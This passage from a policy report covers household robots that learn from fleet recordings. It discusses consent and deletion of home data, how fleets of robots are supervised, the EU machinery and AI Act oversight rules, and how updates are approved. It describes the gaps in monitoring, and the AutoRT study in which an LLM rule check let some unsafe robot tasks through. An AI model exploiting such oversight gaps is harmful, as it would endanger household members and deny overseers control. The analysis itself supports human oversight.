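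Operators' corrections influence how a robot handles particular problems, but not what it is trained to achieve, which depends on how success is defined. Operators also work for the company, so even if they controlled everything the robot learned, the people living with it would not have that control.

### What a household can see or refuse

Amin and colleagues do not describe any way for a household to see or refuse what its robot contributes. The omission is understandable in a study of the company's own robots, but Physical Intelligence also wants to learn from robots that other companies have in use. It has already added data from the robot maker Weave to the early training of its shared model, and reports that this reduced missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50% per load of laundry on Weave's robots. If any such data comes from customers' homes, those customers are helping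 to train a model for other companies too.

Since October 2026, developers have been able to build on Physical Intelligence's models through an online service. They upload their own data, adapt a model to it and run the result on the company's servers, according to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). A household could therefore have a contract with another company while Physical Intelligence's servers handle what the household's robot sees. What the robots learn could also spread widely. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's newer model, π0.7, folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller ones. It is unclear whether the company used RECAP to train π0.7.

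A robot whose model runs on a remote server has to send its camera views there to work, so refusing to share training data does not keep the images at home. The 96 robots also sent complete recordings. A typical phone-packing attempt took up 1.58 gigabytes, so the day's attempts would have come to about 15 terabytes. A household's refusal would need to cover storage as well as training, so that the server discarded the images after using them to choose the next movement.

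Householders also cannot assume that a company will delete the recording of a failed attempt. RECAP trains on failures as well as successes, so if a child runs in front of the robot and makes it drop a plate, the recording is still useful. *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses failures more sparingly, to find relevant successes rather than as examples to imitate.

As with NEO, a company could let households refuse and still collect enough data. The RECAP robots improved with a few hundred attempts per task, and the largest 2026 experiment used only 96 robots. Real kitchens vary far more than the tables in these experiments, so a company might need data from more than 96 homes, but not from all of them.

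Because RECAP trains in rounds, an app could also show the household, before each round, which attempts and corrections the company planned to use, and let people remove any of them. This would be much harder with continuous updates like Wang and colleagues', where a recording can influence the shared model within hours. A company that preferred continuous updates could wait a while before using home recordings, as Tau could, and run the faster updates on recordings from its own test sites.

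What a robot has learned is easier to reverse, at least in part, with RECAP than with many other methods, because each round starts again from the same general model instead of continuing from the previous round's specialist. If a family withdrew its recordings, the company could leave them out of the next round at no extra cost. It could also run a new round immediately, which would cost about $1,000 on average at $5 per GPU-hour.

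Some influence would remain, because other robots may have made their later attempts with a model trained on the family's recordings, and those attempts would stay in the training data. If the company had also used the recordings to train the general model, as it did with Weave's data, removing them would require far more computation.

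## Supervising a fleet: operator ratios, AutoRT and EU machinery law

An operator can correct a robot only while watching it, and a company with thousands of robots in homes could not afford an operator for each. It has to decide which robots operators watch and when, and who checks a new model before it reaches every home.

### Ranking robots by how much they need help

Companies such as Amazon and Waymo already have remote staff who step in when a robot gets stuck. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how to share such staff among robots that also learn from the help. Most earlier methods paired one person with one robot. Some relied on the person to notice trouble, which works badly with many robots because people tire and cannot watch them all. In Fleet-DAgger, the robots signal when they need help.

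At every moment, software gives each robot a priority score and sends any free person to the highest-scoring robot without a helper. That person stays for a minimum time, to avoid constant switching. The researchers' best version gives top priority to robots that cannot continue, such as one that has fallen over. Robots that are uncertain what to do rank second, with uncertainty measured by how much several neural networks' predictions of the next movement differ. Robots that another network predicts will soon need a physical reset rank last. Early in training, the software leaves fallen robots where they are so that people can spend their time teaching the others.

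Hoque and colleagues measured the results as return on human effort:

return = (M / N) × tasks completed / (1 + human time)

M is the number of people and N is the number of robots. Suppose two people spend 59 units of time helping ten robots complete 300 chores. The return is 2/10 × 300 / (1 + 59) = 1. If a better ranking cuts the time to 29 units for the same 300 chores, the return doubles to 2.

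In simulation, ten people supervised 100 robots on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robot hand. The best version achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. It did less well on the cube task, where robots mostly dropped the cube again after being reset. In a physical test, two people supervised four robot arms over the internet as the arms pushed blocks, and the advantage was small. One reason may be that people choose arbitrarily between equally good movements, which makes a robot look uncertain when it needs no help.

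The simulated supervisors were algorithms, and the method assumes that people understand a robot's situation at once. But an operator who connects to a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen first has to find out where the mugs go. The ranking would also miss some of the mistakes that matter most in a home, because a robot can walk into an occupied bathroom without registering uncertainty, and then no operator is called. Sending an operator to whichever robot ranks highest conflicts with letting owners approve each session, as 1X reportedly does, because a robot whose owner refuses has to stop or continue without help.

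### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose 20 household robots each need help three times an hour, for four minutes each time:

20 × 3 × 4 = 240 minutes of help per hour

That fills four operators' time, leaving none for breaks or for catching up after a busy spell. If requests come at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula suggests that even with five operators, more than half of the requests would wait, for about four minutes on average. With six, just over a quarter would wait, for about two minutes. (The formula somewhat overstates the delays, because a waiting robot cannot send another request.) A robot holding a hot dish therefore needs a safe way to wait. An operator would also look through each household robot's cameras for 12 minutes of every hour.

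Newer robots may need much less help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long one robot needed a person's help while training on four tasks. In the easiest case, it needed help for 21 seconds in about 41 minutes. Ten robots that behaved the same way would occupy one shared operator 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. These figures are projected from one robot, and averages do not show how often two robots would need help at once.

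In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised 12 real robots. One sat at a remote-control station and took over robots in trouble. The other walked among the robots, called for takeovers and reset the objects. An AI model also predicted when a robot needed help. The robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four tasks. In a home, the resident would probably have to do the second person's job without pay.

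More robots do not always help if people have to correct them. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, adding robots to the stage that used human corrections eventually stopped improving results on two tasks and made them worse on a third. Limited human attention may explain this. The later stage, with 96 robots, needed no corrections, but a fault still occurred every 22 minutes on average. Software restarted the affected robot's programs while the others kept working, so faults took up only 1.3% of robot time. People still had to repair hardware and reset the scene.

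As robots need less help, people see less of what the robots do. Twenty robots working for eight hours produce 160 hours of video, and one reviewer can watch eight hours of it, or 5%, in a working day. If a robot does something worrying for a few seconds, a reviewer who watches a random 5% has about a one in 20 chance of seeing it. Watching 5% of the video from 10,000 robots would take 500 reviewers, and adding reviewers means that more strangers see inside people's homes.

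Software can choose what to watch, but it needs the right criteria. Zhai and colleagues use a model that divides recordings into parts where the robot makes progress, idles, causes a failure or recovers, and keeps the useful parts for training. Like RECAP's scoring, the model might count polite waiting against a robot, in this case by classifying the wait as idling and discarding it.

### AutoRT: robots that chose their own tasks

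Google DeepMind had earlier tried to reduce the human attention its robots needed by letting them find their own tasks. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi et al., 2024) reports that 53 one-armed, wheeled robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings over seven months.

A robot first drove to a spot with objects nearby. One AI model described the robot's camera images, and a language model proposed tasks, such as picking up a bag of crisps. The language model then checked each task against written rules and either rejected it or assigned it to a scripted picking routine, a learned policy or a human operator. Software picked one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempted it.

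The researchers called the rules a "robot constitution" and based some of them on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first rule was that a robot may not injure a human being. The researchers ranked protecting the robot above obeying people because they thought people might ask for things that would damage it. Other rules excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects, electrical devices or objects heavier than a book.

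In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, the researchers judged 31 unsuitable. The check rejected 17 of these, along with 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 it missed were all proposed to human operators, who refused them. A robot working without an operator would lack that second safeguard.

Ahn and colleagues also set up scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals, and prompted the model to propose unsafe tasks. The check caught 4 of 36 unsuitable proposals without the rules and 34 with them. Even when the model had the rules for both proposing and checking tasks, 5 of the 30 tasks that passed were unsafe or impossible. The researchers concluded that written rules do not remove the need for human supervision.

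In AutoRT, one person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. Unless a barrier surrounded the robots, the supervisor had to keep all of them in sight. Each robot also had an emergency stop button and paused if the force on its joints was too high. The button works just as well in a home, but an operator in another city cannot press it or see the whole room.

None of AutoRT's rules limited what a robot could look at or record, although people worked in the buildings where the robots operated. A company could add rules against picking up letters or opening closed doors, but AutoRT's results suggest that the check for compliance would sometimes fail.

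AutoRT's robots were better at finding tasks than at doing them. About 95% of attempts used the scripted routine, which succeeded 21% of the time, while the learned policy succeeded less than 5% of the time. In 2025, Google DeepMind followed up with ASIMOV, a set of safety tests based partly on hospital injury reports, and found that rules written and revised by software did better on the tests than rules written by people. The 2026 fleets described above practise tasks their developers choose, which makes the robots easier to supervise but their tasks less varied.

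### What EU law requires of machines that change after sale

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027, the corrected date according to IBF Solutions. It has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. If software performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm near a person, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data about the software's safety decisions and keep that data for a year. It must also be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to keep it safe.

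Other requirements apply to machinery in general. The control system must allow a log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after sale, covering five years from each upload. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely. Manufacturers must avoid designs that require people to concentrate on monitoring for long periods. This requirement favours alerts over having someone watch many screens.

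These requirements concern physical safety and give residents little insight into what a robot has learned. Both logs exist only to prove compliance when a national authority requests them. The duty to allow correction does not require that a household be able to undo a change it dislikes. The limit to a defined task also suits a factory arm better than a generalist robot, whose maker might define its task as broadly as "housework".

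The Machinery Regulation contains no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving", according to the testing company Intertek (2025), which thinks the term covers more than many technologists would expect. A robot that adjusts its own model at home seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a robot qualifies if its model changes only when the company sends a new one, even though residents may see the same changes in its behaviour.

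An outside body must assess some of these systems before sale. According to a European Parliament summary, six categories require this, one of which is self-evolving machine-learning components that ensure safety. A learned detector that stops the robot near a child could fall into this category, but a model that only folds shirts probably would not.

Many household robots may fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum is clearly such an appliance. A humanoid sold to families for housework, like NEO, probably is too, although the category wasn't developed with humanoids in mind. The exclusion would probably not apply if a company like Tau used the same humanoid for a commercial cleaning service in Europe, so a robot's safety rules could depend on who owned it.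 The EU's general product safety law would still cover gaps for consumers, and it requires companies to consider a product's learning functions when they assess its safety.

### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop them. People must also be able to reverse a system's outputs, such as its decisions, but this requirement does not extend to its training.

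In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how this duty applies to machinery. It is separate from the proposed changes to data protection law. Article 14 will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN, a German body concerned with safety standards, reports in its article *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, expects the change to spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act.

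That simplification is reasonable, but it leaves two gaps. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, machinery will be subject to rules on self-evolving behaviour but to no equivalent of Article 14. The Commission's list of what to carry over also omits the AI Act's duty on organisations that use high-risk systems to assign trained people to oversee them. A cleaning company could then have robots designed for oversight without that law requiring it to employ enough people to oversee them.

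A household robot outside the Machinery Regulation could still come under Article 14 through the law on radio equipment, because it uses Wi-Fi. The duty would apply directly from 2 August 2028, but only if the robot's AI counted as high-risk. This depends partly on whether the AI is a "safety component", a term that the European Union narrowed in 2026 to exclude AI meant solely for purposes such as convenience or automation. A maker could argue that this excludes a model for loading dishwashers. But the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, for example by making a robot drop a pan on a toddler. The robot would also have to be a product for which the law requires outside assessment, which is uncertain too, so families can't count on Article 14 to protect them.

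### Testing and approving an update

Makers of household humanoids appear to have published very little about how they approve updates. It is unclear who at 1X or Figure decides that a new model is ready for homes, which tests it must pass, or whether an owner can refuse it.

In *HELP*, software automatically sends new model parameters to the servers that control the robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots in the same fleet could be running different model versions at the same time. Both papers show what is technically possible, but the robots were supervised research robots, so the papers do not show that companies update robots in homes the same way.

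The 120 trials of each model in *Learning from Fleet Experience* are a good test of whether a robot can pack a phone, but they say little about rare accidents. If a model caused no serious accident in 120 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)¹²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.025

If 10,000 robots each did ten chores a day, an accident rate of 2.5% per chore would mean 2,500 accidents a day. To show that the rate was below one in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 attempts without a serious accident. The 96-robot fleet would take about a month to make that many attempts at its phone-packing pace. Tests on one task would also give little evidence about accident rates on other tasks.

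A company could reduce this risk by releasing each update in stages, first at its own test sites, then in a few hundred homes whose owners had volunteered, and only later to everyone. It should also repeat old tests, because training can make a model worse at things it used to do well.

EU law does not clearly require a new outside assessment for each update, even for robots that count as machinery. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that the manufacturer planned is not a "substantial modification". The manufacturer's original risk assessment must cover the foreseeable ways a self-evolving machine will change, but it is hard to foresee what a robot will learn from recordings of thousands of kitchens.

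### Whether owners can decline or reverse an update

An owner may have good reason to refuse an update, for example if the new model is faster but handles her grandmother's china more roughly than the old one did. If the model runs on the robot, the company could keep the previous version there and let her switch back. If it runs on the company's servers, she depends on the company to keep the old version available.

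The best argument against letting owners refuse updates is safety. A company that discovers its robots sometimes grab children's hands should be able to fix them all at once, and supporting many old versions is expensive. But most updates don't fix problems like this, so the company could make urgent safety and security fixes compulsory and let owners postpone changes to how the robot does chores. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to provide security updates separately from functionality updates where technically feasible, which should make this split easier.

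Owners would also need to know what they were accepting, and "improved laundry performance" is too vague. A useful notice would list the changed behaviours, give test results for both versions, and identify any task the new model does worse. The company could keep the old version available for at least a month, since a household may not discover a problem until the robot next does a particular chore.

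Switching back would change only one household's robot, while everyone else's kept running a model that may have learned from that home.
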